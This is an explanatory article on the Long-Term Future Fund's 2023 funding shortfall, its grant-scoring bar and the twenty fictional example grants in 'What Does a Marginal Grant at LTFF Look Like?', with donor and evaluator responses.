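# "What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?": the Long-Term Future Fund's funding bar

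## The fund, its 2023 shortfall and how it scored applications

Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023. Both worked for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made small grants, mostly for work on AI safety. The post lists twenty fictional grants, sorted by how much money the fund would have to raise before it paid for them, to show donors what an extra donation was likely to buy. The fund has since closed, a decision its managers announced in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

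The LTFF started in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, which ran four donor-supported funds for the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, where money or effort does the most good. Many are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The LTFF's stated aim was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, chiefly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes, such as those that advanced AI or an engineered pandemic might cause. It specialised in early-stage projects, many of them the work of one person, and largely left established organisations to other funders. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, about 30%, with grants totalling about $9.1M. The average grant was $34,600.

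### The shortfall

By mid-2023 the fund had more good applications than it could pay for. Applications had averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, and the fund's managers thought their quality had risen too. Oliver Habryka, one of the longer-serving managers, attributed this partly to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. Many of its participants were applying for money to continue research they had begun there. Lawrence Chan, a recently joined guest manager, reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them.

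Donations, meanwhile, had dropped. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, which Zhang and Parikh wrote under their usernames, Linch and calebp (2023), attributed much of the drop to the collapse of FTX in November 2022. (The EAIF is a sister fund for effective altruism projects.) FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Its failure also left other longtermist organisations short of money, so more of them were asking for help. Weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices probably reduced what the LTFF's own donors could give.

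Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had historically supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money. In the summer of 2023, it replaced its fixed grants to the fund with 2:1 matching. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5M. Gifts from some very large funders did not qualify.

*EA Funds organisational update* explained the reasons. The two organisations shared staff, including Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and both wanted more distance. Some fund managers had come to believe they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Claire Zabel, who oversaw the relationship at Open Philanthropy, described the match as a way to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the fund and liked it, and warned against reading it as a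 strong endorsement. The match meant that money the LTFF had been able to count on now depended on how much other people gave.

In early July the fund had just under $1M in reserve, about one month's spending at that spring's rate. It responded by putting on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the applications its managers had already judged good enough to fund.

At the end of August Linch and calebp wrote that the fund needed $6.2M over six months. Of this, $6M was for grants, at $1M a month, a rate they took from Bergal's estimate of what the fund could usefully spend at its earlier, lower bar. The other $200,000 was the fund's share of EA Funds' running costs. EA Funds still raised money for those costs separately, and all public donations went to grantees, but they included the $200,000 in anticipation of a change to this arrangement. On past trends, individuals would give about $0.7M.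 Open Philanthropy would add $1.4M, for a total of $2.1M, which left a gap of $4.1M.

Donors would have to cover more than a third of the gap because Open Philanthropy capped its matching at $3.5M. Matching the expected donations would use $1.4M of that, leaving $2.1M to match another $1.05M from donors. Together, the $2.1M and the $1.05M would cover $3.15M of the gap. Donors would have to give the remaining $0.95M unmatched, bringing the extra amount needed from them to $2M.

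The earlier *EA Funds organisational update* had given a much more favourable estimate, a gap of $3.84M that another $1.27M in donations would close. This assumed that Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar donated. On the update's own figures, donors would have given $1.99M in total and Open Philanthropy would have owed nearly $4M, about half a million over its limit. With the limit applied, closing the gap would have taken about $1.78M in extra donations. The target was not very settled either. The list of example grants, published less than three weeks before the August appeal, had put it at roughly $5M.

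In a reply under the August appeal, Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was worth as much to the fund as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had run out. He called these numbers mostly a gut impression. Most of the six-month figure reflects the match, which turned $100 into $300, and only the remaining $50 or so reflects the delay. Habryka thought the next $1.3M (about $430,000 before matching) would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2M.

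### How an application got its score

Each application went first to one fund manager, called the principal investigator. The investigator looked into the likely benefits, the drawbacks and the cost, and gave a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above the funding bar.

It is not entirely clear how many people usually contributed to that average. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) contains somewhat different answers. Zhang said that about two or three managers rated each application. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that the number tended to be higher for applications near the bar and for those where a mistake would have worse consequences. Habryka, though, wrote that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then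 checked the result. He also estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, which makes his account easy to believe. For many applications, the average may have reflected little more than one manager's judgment.

The bar changed with the money available. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh wrote their post. In 2021 and 2022, as Zhang recalled in the September session, the fund was to some degree trying to keep its bar level with Open Philanthropy's, because it thought longtermist funders should share a standard. Bergal arrived at the 2.5 bar by looking at funding gaps and resources across the field. The bar rose to 2.9 only because the LTFF was running out of cash, so Zhang expected its marginal grants that summer to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's.

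Many applications scored close to the bar, so even a 0.4-point increase on a scale from −5 to +5 could exclude many grants. The fund calculated that the 2.5 bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming its rating standards stayed the same. The grants on hold in the summer of 2023 were those rated between the old bar of 2.5 and the new bar of 2.9. If they were the lowest-rated 40% that the fund had reported, raising the bar removed 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made.

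A reader of *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* asked whether a score of zero had a particular meaning. One manager replied that, in principle, zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do more harm than good in expectation, ignoring its cost. In practice, this manager usually gave a score far below the bar but above zero when a project seemed slightly harmful and the manager was not very confident in that judgement, so that better-informed colleagues could outvote it. A second manager gave negative scores in such cases, with a note offering to change or delete them if others felt strongly. The fund had briefly tried weighted voting but dropped it.

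These two habits could produce different decisions from the same opinion. In an invented example, two managers like an application and score it 4, while a third suspects that it is mildly harmful. The average is 2.83 if the third manager follows the first habit and gives it 0.5, but 2.33 if they follow the second and give it −1.

| Period | Funding bar | Scores of 4, 4 and 0.5 (average 2.83) | Scores of 4, 4 and −1 (average 2.33) |
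|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Funded | Funded |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Funded | Rejected |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Rejected | Rejected |

Under the 2.5 bar, the outcome depends entirely on how the doubtful manager prefers to express doubt. At 2.9 the application fails either way, despite two enthusiastic votes, because the third score would have to be above 0.7 for it to pass. A higher bar therefore gave each sceptic more power. The second manager's offer to withdraw a score also mattered a good deal, because without the −1 the average in this example goes back up to 4.

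### From scores to a list of example grants

Zhang and Parikh built their list from these averages. Parikh ranked every application from the previous six months by its average score, then added up the costs from the top down to find how much the fund would spend at any given bar. Suppose, using invented figures, that the four best applications scored 4.1, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.6, and that each cost $50,000. A fund with $100,000 could afford the first two and would have to set its bar between 3.0 and 3.6. With $200,000 it could afford all four, with a bar just under 2.6.

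Parikh next divided the ranked applications into the post's five tiers, according to the total six-month budget at which the fund would reach them: $100,000, $1M, $5M, $7.5M and $10M. The two authors drew applications at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones that represented the tier without exposing a real applicant. Each tier contains only applications that the next smaller budget would not cover. With $1.2M, for example, the fund would pay for roughly everything in the first two tiers and up to $200,000 worth of projects from the $5M tier.

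The $5M budget corresponded to a bar of 2.5 and the $7.5M budget to a bar of 2.0, while the current bar of 2.9 corresponded to a budget between $1M and $5M. These figures applied only to that half-year's applications. When the bar had actually been 2.0, the fund never spent as much as $7.5M in six months, because too few applications cleared it.

"What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?" calls the process "highly qualitative" and expresses doubt that the final ranking represents any one manager's views very well. Managers scoring an application were generally trying to estimate how likely it was to reach the bar, not how much good it would do per dollar. These two measures can favor different projects. A safe project that is sure to be slightly better than the bar might deserve a high score on the first measure, and a long shot with a small chance of enormous value might deserve a low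 one, even if the long shot would do more good per dollar on average. Explicit calculations were uncommon, and one manager guessed that colleagues wrote them out for between 5% and 20% of grants. Another preferred to compare applications with a grant that was only just worth making. If a new application cost five times as much as that grant, the manager would consider whether funding it was better than making five grants like the cheaper one.

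Managers also took less care over scores far from the bar, since deciding between a 3.8 and a 4.3 mattered little once an application was clearly in or out. That was sensible for a busy fund making yes-or-no decisions, but it makes parts of the ranking less reliable. The bar was mostly 2.5 when the applications were scored, so the ranking should be most reliable around that score, where the $5M tier ends and the $7.5M tier begins. Scores are much rougher at the bottom and at the top, where the order determines what belongs in the $100,000 tier.

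The fictional descriptions contain little about the applicants, although the fund's decisions depended heavily on the person and their fit with the project. For that reason, "What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?" discourages applicants from copying the projects in the higher-ranked tiers. It also assumes that applications would not improve if the fund received more money, which it describes as conservative.

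### Why the marginal grant matters to a donor

Zhang and Parikh thought that donors often misjudge which grants their money pays for. The LTFF funded its strongest applications first, and would have done so without any one donor's help. A gift of $50,000 in August 2023, enough for about one and a half grants, let the fund go a little further down its ranked list and approve work that had been just short of the bar. The value of these marginal grants could be well below the average of everything the fund supported, even though donors may suppose that they are paying for a charity's average work, or even its best. A donor choosing between the LTFF and another charity should compare the marginal grants of the two rather than their proudest achievements.

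The reasoning depends on the fund spending what it receives. If it had saved extra donations, a gift in 2023 might have paid for an excellent project in 2026. The LTFF spread its money over a few months but generally did not save from one year to the next. A windfall would lead it to seek out more applications and lower the bar. Its managers did not regard themselves as experts on when longtermists should spend. They also could not invest the money as boldly as a private donor or a large foundation, and donors had complained about funds that were slow to pay out.

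Matching complicates the comparison. A donor who gave $1,000 moved $3,000 to the fund, because Open Philanthropy added $2,000. "What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?" told donors to give elsewhere if another organisation's marginal work was better than the LTFF's by a factor of between one and three, depending on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's money. If the $2,000 would otherwise have achieved nothing, the alternative had to be three times as good per dollar to be the better choice. If it would have done as much good elsewhere, the match added nothing, and any alternative better than the LTFF's marginal grant was worth preferring. Zabel had said that the money would probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. For a donor who thought well of those grants, the right factor was much closer to one than to three.

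## Twenty example grants, from a $100,000 budget to a $10 million one

Most of Zhang and Parikh's twenty fictional grants would support one person for a year or less. One has only an hourly rate, and the rest cost between $2,000 and $120,000. The table shows two or three from each tier.

| Six-month budget | Matching bar | Some of the grants it would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | A year of research into new ways that AI models fail ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at an AI safety institution ($40,000) |
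| $1M | Not given | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year of interpretability research ($120,000) |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months of work on safety evaluations ($75,000); AI safety training and research for a cybersecurity PhD graduate ($50 an hour); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer scientist to try a new research area ($85,000); extra human evaluations for a study of language models ($11,000) |
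| $10M | Lower than the fund had ever used | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research ($40,000); travel to present a paper ($2,000) |

The August 2023 bar of 2.9 fell between the $1M and $5M budgets, probably near $3M. If the 40% of grants that the fund had put on hold cost about as much as the rest, the grants it was still approving would use $3M of the $5M. About half the money in the $5M tier would then go to grants it was still approving and half to those on hold. The tier's five examples could belong to either half, because Zhang and Parikh did not give scores for them.

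"What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?" uses a $1.2M budget as an illustration, which leaves $200,000 for the $5M tier. That would cover all five of the tier's examples, even if the cybersecurity graduate worked for most of a year. But the tier represents $4M of spending, or about 115 projects at the fund's average grant of $34,600, and most of them would get nothing.

By the same arithmetic, the whole $10M budget would pay for about 290 grants. Twenty random examples are a small sample of those, so the absence of some kind of project from a tier is little evidence that no such project belongs there. Zhang also blended applications, so a description may combine the dollar amount from one with the qualifications from another.

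The lowest and highest tiers are the least realistic. The three examples at $100,000 add up to $99,000, but Zhang and Parikh thought that many managers would quit if the fund had so little. Those who stayed would probably consider passing applications to other funders more important than spending the money. With $10M, the fund might have skipped the last tier and started its own projects, or reconsidered its policy against saving. However much it raised, it would not have funded anything it thought harmful on balance. The $1M tier was much more realistic, since the fund's reserves and firm promises totaled about that much.

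### Training and career changes

Four of the examples, each in a different tier, involve people with technical backgrounds who wanted to move into AI safety or get better at it. The physics PhD student, who asked for $7,500 over four months, was in the $1M tier and therefore above the August bar. The cybersecurity graduate, in the $5M tier, planned to learn about AI safety while researching security questions that matter for AI governance.

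The computer scientist in the $7.5M tier also had a PhD, and had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, which had not produced substantial results. The applicant now wanted $85,000 to spend a year on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The junior software engineer was in the last tier, despite already doing alignment research at a well-known institution.

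Cost may explain part of this order, because managers considered it when they scored applications. The physics student asked for less than $1,900 a month, while the computer scientist asked for about $7,100 and the engineer about $6,700. But a low cost did not guarantee a high ranking. The $10M tier also includes $12,000 to help a student who had written a bachelor's thesis on existential risk take a master's degree in philosophy. Another master's degree in that tier, in conflict and security with a concentration on AI, would have cost $75,000.

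The size of a stipend also reflects an applicant's other options more than the quality of the project. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a report on sixteen months of real grants, Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues explained that managers often offered about 70% of what the person would earn in industry, especially to new and unproven applicants. This rule was meant to let people change careers without a huge sacrifice, while saving money and discouraging anyone who mainly wanted an easy income. Managers could depart from it, and the real grants vary widely. A PhD-level mathematician received $5,300 for a three-month move into AI safety in March 2023, close to the physics student's rate. Another recipient got $110,000 for a year of training in 2022.

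Among the twenty descriptions, only the computer scientist's mentions how an earlier grant turned out, and the fund had little such information. A reader of the April report asked what fraction of training-grant recipients were doing useful work several years later. One manager replied that the fund had been making many such grants for only a few years, but that recipients often moved into valuable work soon afterwards. Informal internal checks had been encouraging, and the fund was arranging more formal evaluations with outside groups. So in August 2023, managers were ranking training grants mostly by how promising the applicant looked.

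### Research

All five research examples are about AI, and most are about making it safer, so they show more clearly how much the applicant matters. The grant in the $100,000 tier would pay a highly recommended applicant with a PhD in theoretical computer science, living somewhere cheap, to look for new failures in models that outperform people at particular tasks. In the $1M tier, the applicant is a machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. In the $5M tier, a recent master's graduate would work with a senior researcher on evaluations, which test whether a model is safe.

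The requests in the last two tiers are for additions to existing work. One is for more human judgements in a study of fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a language model's behaviour. The other would send a machine learning PhD student to a prestigious conference to present an alignment paper that the managers did not think was particularly impactful. At $2,000, it is the smallest of the examples. Linch and colleagues mentioned in September that Effective Ventures, the charity that administered the fund, preferred not to process grants below about that amount.

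The conference's prestige evidently did not make up for doubts about the paper, and the engineer and the philosophy student were in the last tier despite their well-known institutions. The fund seems to have wanted evidence about the person from someone who knew the work.

The real grants support this reading. In the *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner, despite disagreeing quite strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. Habryka thought Turner had done good work within those directions and produced more insight than he had expected. He thought it especially important to reward someone who had shown him to be partly wrong, and he considered the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years.

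Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, had similar doubts about a $167,480 grant to four people who were studying how to detect dishonesty in advanced AI systems. He thought their approach might improve monitoring slightly but would contribute little to a full solution, and none of them had an established research record. Strong references from two researchers made him much keener on the grant. Larsen began by asking whether the project would help if it succeeded. A good reference could make up for a project seeming only moderately useful, but probably not for one he thought useless.

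Mentors seem to have mattered for much the same reason. A reader asked whether three people who were each too weak to get a grant alone might get one as a group. One manager thought it unlikely, unless the group gave them better mentors or had shown that it kept its members on track. Zhang said in September that when junior people applied to do AI governance research, he looked for access to good mentors and experience with fairly independent work. He thought mentors made people working alone less likely to lose direction or become depressed.

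The tiers also seem to differ little by topic. Zhang and Parikh did not count the descriptions this way, but twelve of the twenty are about AI, two are about biosecurity, and six are about something else or are too general to classify. AI accounts for four of the seven examples in the top two tiers, three of the five in the middle one, and five of the eight in the bottom two. These shares are nearly the same, though a few different random draws could have changed them.

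The descriptions are weaker evidence about the applicants. All three in the $100,000 tier contain praise, such as "vital" or "highly-recommended", which is much rarer further down the list. But Zhang wrote the descriptions after Parikh had sorted the applications, so he may have included some of the praise to explain a high rank he already knew about.

Grants with similar short descriptions can fall on opposite sides of the funding bar. In January 2023, when the bar was 2.5, the fund gave $10,000 for human evaluations of methods for aligning language models. The fictional request for $11,000 sounds almost identical, but its tier puts it below 2.5. Perhaps the fictional applicant was weaker, or extra evaluations added less to a study that already had some, but a donor can't tell from the list.

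### The borderline applicant

Zhang also described a type of applicant that the fund would neither obviously accept nor obviously reject. This person is about to graduate, or has recently graduated, from an Ivy League or comparable university and wants to do independent research in an important field, but the fund's managers do not find the proposal very compelling. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the project, while the managers and some of the fund's advisers are not. Other such applicants want to take an introductory course on AI safety, or to spend time reading and working out which global catastrophic risks are most pressing before they change careers.

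They have usually shown some interest already, for example by joining a local effective altruism group or a reading group on existential risk. They also seem more competent than average or have some related experience, but they are not exceptional. Zhang would think better of the application if he saw more dedication, a longer record of relevant work, signs of unusual talent, or other reasons to expect that funding the applicant early might be especially valuable.

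Dishonesty would count against the applicant, as would a tendency to take risky actions without consulting others. So would rumours of bad behaviour not serious enough for Community Health to investigate (this is the effective altruism movement's team for such concerns). Nearly all of these considerations are about the person. A brilliant research plan could presumably help too, but Zhang was describing applicants without one.

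He placed the median applicant of this kind, with no special evidence either way, a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0. That is in the $7.5M tier, among grants the fund would have made before November 2022 but not afterwards. This is odd, because he had introduced such an applicant as relatively close to the current bar of 2.9. The description probably fits a wide range of applicants, with only the better ones near 2.9. In the question session that Linch and colleagues held in September, Daniel Eth called such a grant well below the current threshold.

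Eth thought much of the value of these grants came from the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, even if the project itself achieved little. This makes the grants similar to early investments in companies, where a few successes have to make up for many disappointments. It also explains why Zhang cared so much about signs of exceptional talent, which the fund could look for even when the proposed research was dull.

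Eth also used Zhang's description to estimate the value of a researcher who was only just worth funding, and who would have to look somewhat stronger than this applicant. Such a person costs about $100,000 a year. If money earns 10% a year after inflation, $1M would pay for that indefinitely, and $1M in 2023 would grow to about $1.6M by 2028. He concluded that the researcher's labour was worth roughly $1M to $2M in donations in 2028. This is an estimate of what the researcher costs, which matches their value only if funders have set the bar so that the last researcher they support is worth about what they pay.

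### Governance, community work and biosecurity

One of the two governance examples, in the $1M tier, is $50,000 for a technology policy consultant to spend six months advising a US think tank on a new division for existential risk. The other, in the $5M tier, is $2,500 for a researcher with legal expertise to spend two weeks on a paper about how antitrust law affects coordination between AI developers on safety. Both resemble real grants the fund made in March 2023: $26,800 to someone helping to set up an AI governance division at a US think tank, and $1,200 for 40 hours of work to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power.

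Managers disagreed about how useful governance work could be. Lawrence Chan wanted more well-planned proposals, and was interested in work that would slow AI development to give safety researchers more time. Parikh was unsure whether such efforts would help or do harm. He worried that computing power would accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended. Lauro Langosco, another guest manager, was willing to fund promising governance research but saw few easy opportunities. Eth had noticed more disagreement in general about grants meant to do good indirectly, such as those for some governance work, outreach and forecasting.

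Three of the examples are indirect in this way. In the $5M tier, a team of translators and editors would produce a Spanish version of "Most Important Century", a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes. In the $7.5M tier, professional facilitators would teach project management to employees of longtermist organisations for $10,000, and a junior researcher would hire a communications firm to train professionals at such organisations for $58,000. Chan had said he wanted more projects that strengthened the existing longtermist community and fewer that recruited large numbers of new people. The two training projects seem to fit that description, but both fell below 2.5, while the translation, which would presumably reach new readers, did better.

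A score between 2.0 and 2.5 could mean that the managers agreed a project was mediocre, or that one was enthusiastic and another indifferent. Habryka guessed that the most controversial grants were those that might damage the fund's reputation and those meant to help people reason better. He added that the managers had been too busy to discuss many grants, so disagreements had few chances to surface. Zhang also mentioned disputes over unusually high stipends and research that one manager found exciting and others considered useless.

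A stranger example, in the $1M tier, is $32,000 for a former research manager with a repetitive strain injury. It would pay for four months of recovery, including physical therapy, and for exploring independent research, possibly on digital sentience (whether computer systems could have experiences). In September, Parikh expected digital sentience work to become competitive with AI safety grants if the bar came down. Zhang could hardly recall a competitive application that specialised in helping non-humans in the long-term future. The example still ranked above the August bar, perhaps more because the applicant had already worked as a research manager at an effective altruism organisation than because of the possible research topic.

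Biosecurity has one example in the $100,000 tier and one in the $5M tier. The first is $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks working with a biosecurity research organisation. The second is $15,000 to send 10 to 20 mid-career materials engineers to a conference on reducing biological risks. Zhang and Parikh warned in a footnote that the first grant would be controversial at that budget. Some managers and advisers thought that a fund with only $100,000 should not spend any money on biosecurity, but the grant's average score was still high enough to qualify.

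Eth said in September that the fund had historically made too many biosecurity grants and given AI too little priority. Parikh replied that the fund had made most of those grants before FTX collapsed, when money was easier to find, and that it should probably still support outstanding biosecurity work. Eth agreed about the timing but said he still tended to score biosecurity applications lower than his colleagues did. Zhang was less certain than many people in similar positions about the relative value of different kinds of work, and acknowledged that he might not have adjusted enough to the shortage of money.

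The shortage of money had already moved the fund towards Eth's position. A reader wanted the fund to make sure that whoever read an application took AI much more seriously than other existential risks. Zhang guessed that everyone at the fund already did, and noted that nobody had objected to a recent decision to direct nearly all of its limited money to alignment grants. If managers followed that decision strictly, even a biosecurity project with an excellent score would have struggled to get funded. A donation made that September was therefore probably less likely to fund the biosecurity visit or the think-tank fellowship than their places in the top two tiers suggest.

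## How donors, applicants and evaluators responded

Readers of *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* mostly liked it. One donor had been thinking of giving elsewhere because they knew so little about how the LTFF worked, but now expected to keep giving to it. Another reader had been going through the fund's grants database by hand to learn what it supported. The forum moderator who featured the post was sorry that EA Funds would stop publishing every grant, but thought the post largely made up for it. The moderator was now much more likely to recommend the fund, and was surprised that one post had changed their mind so much.

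One would-be applicant, who worked on software for the effective altruism movement, thought his work was less important than the examples. He concluded that perhaps nobody should fund it and that he might do better to earn money and donate it to the LTFF. He may have been right, but the examples included too little about the applicants to be a good basis for deciding, and no fund manager had looked at his case.

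Zhang asked readers whether they wanted a similar post about the EA Infrastructure Fund. One said it would help them work out which community projects were not worth doing. Another wanted a post on how the LTFF judged the results of independent research and training grants instead. The Infrastructure Fund post appeared on October 12, 2023. A month later the forum held a Marginal Funding Week, which invited organisations to explain what they would do with extra money. Parikh thought the August post had probably influenced the decision to hold it, and the forum's announcement links to that post.

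### Objections to the list

One reader objected to how Parikh and Zhang sampled their examples. Each application in a tier had the same chance of selection whatever it cost, but the reader argued that donors should care about impact per dollar, not per grant. The reader suggested making the chance proportional to the size of the grant, and the authors agreed. This could matter a good deal, since the fund's grants ranged from $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th.

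The nineteen fixed-price examples in the draw average about $37,000, close to the fund's actual average. But the four most expensive account for half the total, and all four pay for long periods of AI-related research or study. A donor's dollar was therefore more likely to go to a grant like these than their number on the list suggests.

Another comment asked what share of applications succeeded in each field, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Applications outside AI and biosecurity were so few that a random sample would probably miss them, even if the fund accepted them at the same rate. If 3% of applications were about nuclear risk, a random sample of twenty would more likely than not include none. The reply explained how the fund thought about global catastrophes but gave no success rates, so donors who cared about nuclear risk could not tell whether the fund rejected such projects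 or hardly ever received them.

The worry about discouraging applicants came up again in November, when Parikh published a list of fictional grants that the fund had narrowly rejected. A reader suggested showing grants just above the bar instead, to encourage people near it to apply. The reader argued that people far below the bar would waste their time by applying, and that people far above it would probably apply anyway. The reply was that grants just above the bar looked much the same. Parikh had also worried about putting off promising applicants, but on balance preferred to be open.

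Zhang had already tried to soften the effect of rejections in the September question session. Linch and colleagues record that he told applicants the decisions were noisy and that people, especially younger ones, greatly overestimated his judgement. He said anyone still excited about a project should continue it in their own time or look for other funding. He also mentioned earning to give, which the software developer had been considering.

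### Slow decisions

The complaint about waiting times was more serious because it was an argument against giving the fund more money. Zhang put the median wait at about a month and the average at about two, and called this very bad. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 29 days. A critic noted that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically four. Some applicants waited weeks beyond that and had to send several emails to learn the status of their applications. The critic wrote that if the fund could not answer applicants on time, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

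The managers' figures are compatible with the complaints. If half of applicants heard back within a month and the average wait was two months, the slower half must have waited at least three months on average. The median may also understate the wait for applicants who got a full evaluation. The fund's acceptance rate was 50% without desk rejections (applications it turned down without a full evaluation) and 37.4% with them, so about a quarter of all applications were desk-rejected. If the median includes these and they were all decided within 29 days, only about a third of the applicants who got a full evaluation heard back in that time.

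Zhang called the criticism very fair and said that, as a manager, he had often felt he was not handling the basics well. Parikh disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders, and because the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications with mostly part-time staff. They did not settle whether to compare the fund with other funders or judge it by how much they felt had gone wrong. They agreed that it should give applicants more accurate estimates, but doubted that this would have increased its impact by more than 10%.

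Another manager blamed a roughly fivefold increase in application volume over one or two years. The fund's monthly figures show a smaller increase, about 2.6-fold, between late 2021 and early 2023. A commenter with experience of non-profit fundraising thought a wait of three to six months was normal at traditional foundations, so even the slower half of the LTFF's applicants may not have waited unusually long, though they had been promised faster decisions.

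The shortage of money was itself causing delays, because managers were also trying to find other funders for the applications on hold. Donations would have cleared some of the backlog but would not have given the fund a full-time chair. Habryka favoured only a modest increase in funding, partly because the fund had so few staff.

### Comparisons with other funders

In the September session, Zhang guessed that the LTFF's marginal grants were at least as good per dollar as those of any other large longtermist funder, but said this was a fairly rough opinion. He wrote that competent funders would have detailed estimates of each other's grants and careful reviews of past ones, and that the LTFF had neither.

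His reasons varied by funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made some grants he considered rather bad, without enough visible successes to make up for them. The FTX-backed Future Fund had been trying to spend a lot of money quickly. He thought it was too soon to judge newer funders such as Manifund. His comparison with Open Philanthropy concerned the grants it was making at the time. He was very confused about the value of the last dollar in its large reserves, which matters because an extra donation to the LTFF might ultimately save Open Philanthropy that dollar.

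Zhang also looked for evidence independent of his own opinion of the grants. Other funders had given the LTFF money to distribute, but as far as he knew, it had never given them money to distribute. He admitted that this might only mean the LTFF was hungrier for power or less humble. No large institution had offered to cover the funding gap, which counted against his view.

A lack of funding from Open Philanthropy was not strong evidence that a project was poor. One of its grantmakers, speaking personally, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, and said that many of its staff had no time for more applications.

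In November 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and advises them where to give it, published *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. The group gave the LTFF its top rating and half the budget of a new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. Its researchers thought the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. They criticised its response times and wanted managers to record their reasons for grants more often and in more depth. They attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with so many applications.

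The other half of the budget went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors. The researchers found no clear reason to prefer either fund. Michael Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that Longview's fund made fewer and larger grants, mostly to bigger organisations, and that its processes had less room for improvement. The LTFF supported more AI work and more individuals, and a donation to it was more likely to pay for something that nobody else would have funded. Townsend had suspected that some of the LTFF's small grants were better value than Longview's typical ones, but dropped that view after looking at both funds more closely.

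This does not contradict Zhang's guess, because the researchers could not usefully compare what an extra dollar would achieve at each fund. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and had little expertise in catastrophic risk. They also compared only two funds in this area, which weakens their finding that no alternative was clearly better. Giving What We Can also had conflicts of interest, because it had started Longview's fund and written its public reports, and it belonged to Effective Ventures, the same charity as EA Funds. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, a 2026 page on the LTFF's successor, does not apply the rating to the new fund, because that fund has different managers and a slightly different remit.

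A reader later complained that the recommendation had made the LTFF look comparable to GiveWell, which recommends health programmes in poor countries based on detailed cost-effectiveness estimates. Townsend replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, which might not mean choosing the most thoroughly vetted option.

### The $100,000 video game

The comparison with GiveWell also came up in a 2024 dispute over one grant. In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to the company Lone Pine Games for a game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that does not resist being switched off. Nearly two years later, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum could find no trace of the game. The critic wrote that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. The critic had found many worse cases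 but did not list them.

Habryka, who had been the main evaluator, said he probably would not make the grant again. He had made it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and most early software ventures produce nothing anyway. But he said donors should not expect anything like GiveWell's rigour from people trying to improve the long-term future. He wrote that no such analysis existed and that anyone who wanted it should not give to the LTFF. Another manager added that GiveWell's average grant was more than 100 times the size of the LTFF's, so a fund giving away $40,000 at a time could hardly study each grant as closely.

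This is a good answer to the demand for GiveWell's methods but a weaker defence of the grant. As one commenter argued, it is hard to predict whether a game will be popular, but a developer who takes money to make one should usually make it. A fund manager believed the company had put in the promised hours but conceded that paying in stages might have been better.

Commenters also disagreed about the value of a successful game. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in eleven days. One commenter didn't know of anyone who had gone into AI safety because of it, while another knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI risk through it.

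### A bar in dollars per unit of risk

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had given feedback on the August 2023 post, tried to quantify such judgements. His essay *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published in July 2026 but written years earlier for the charity research group SoGive, proposes prices for reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

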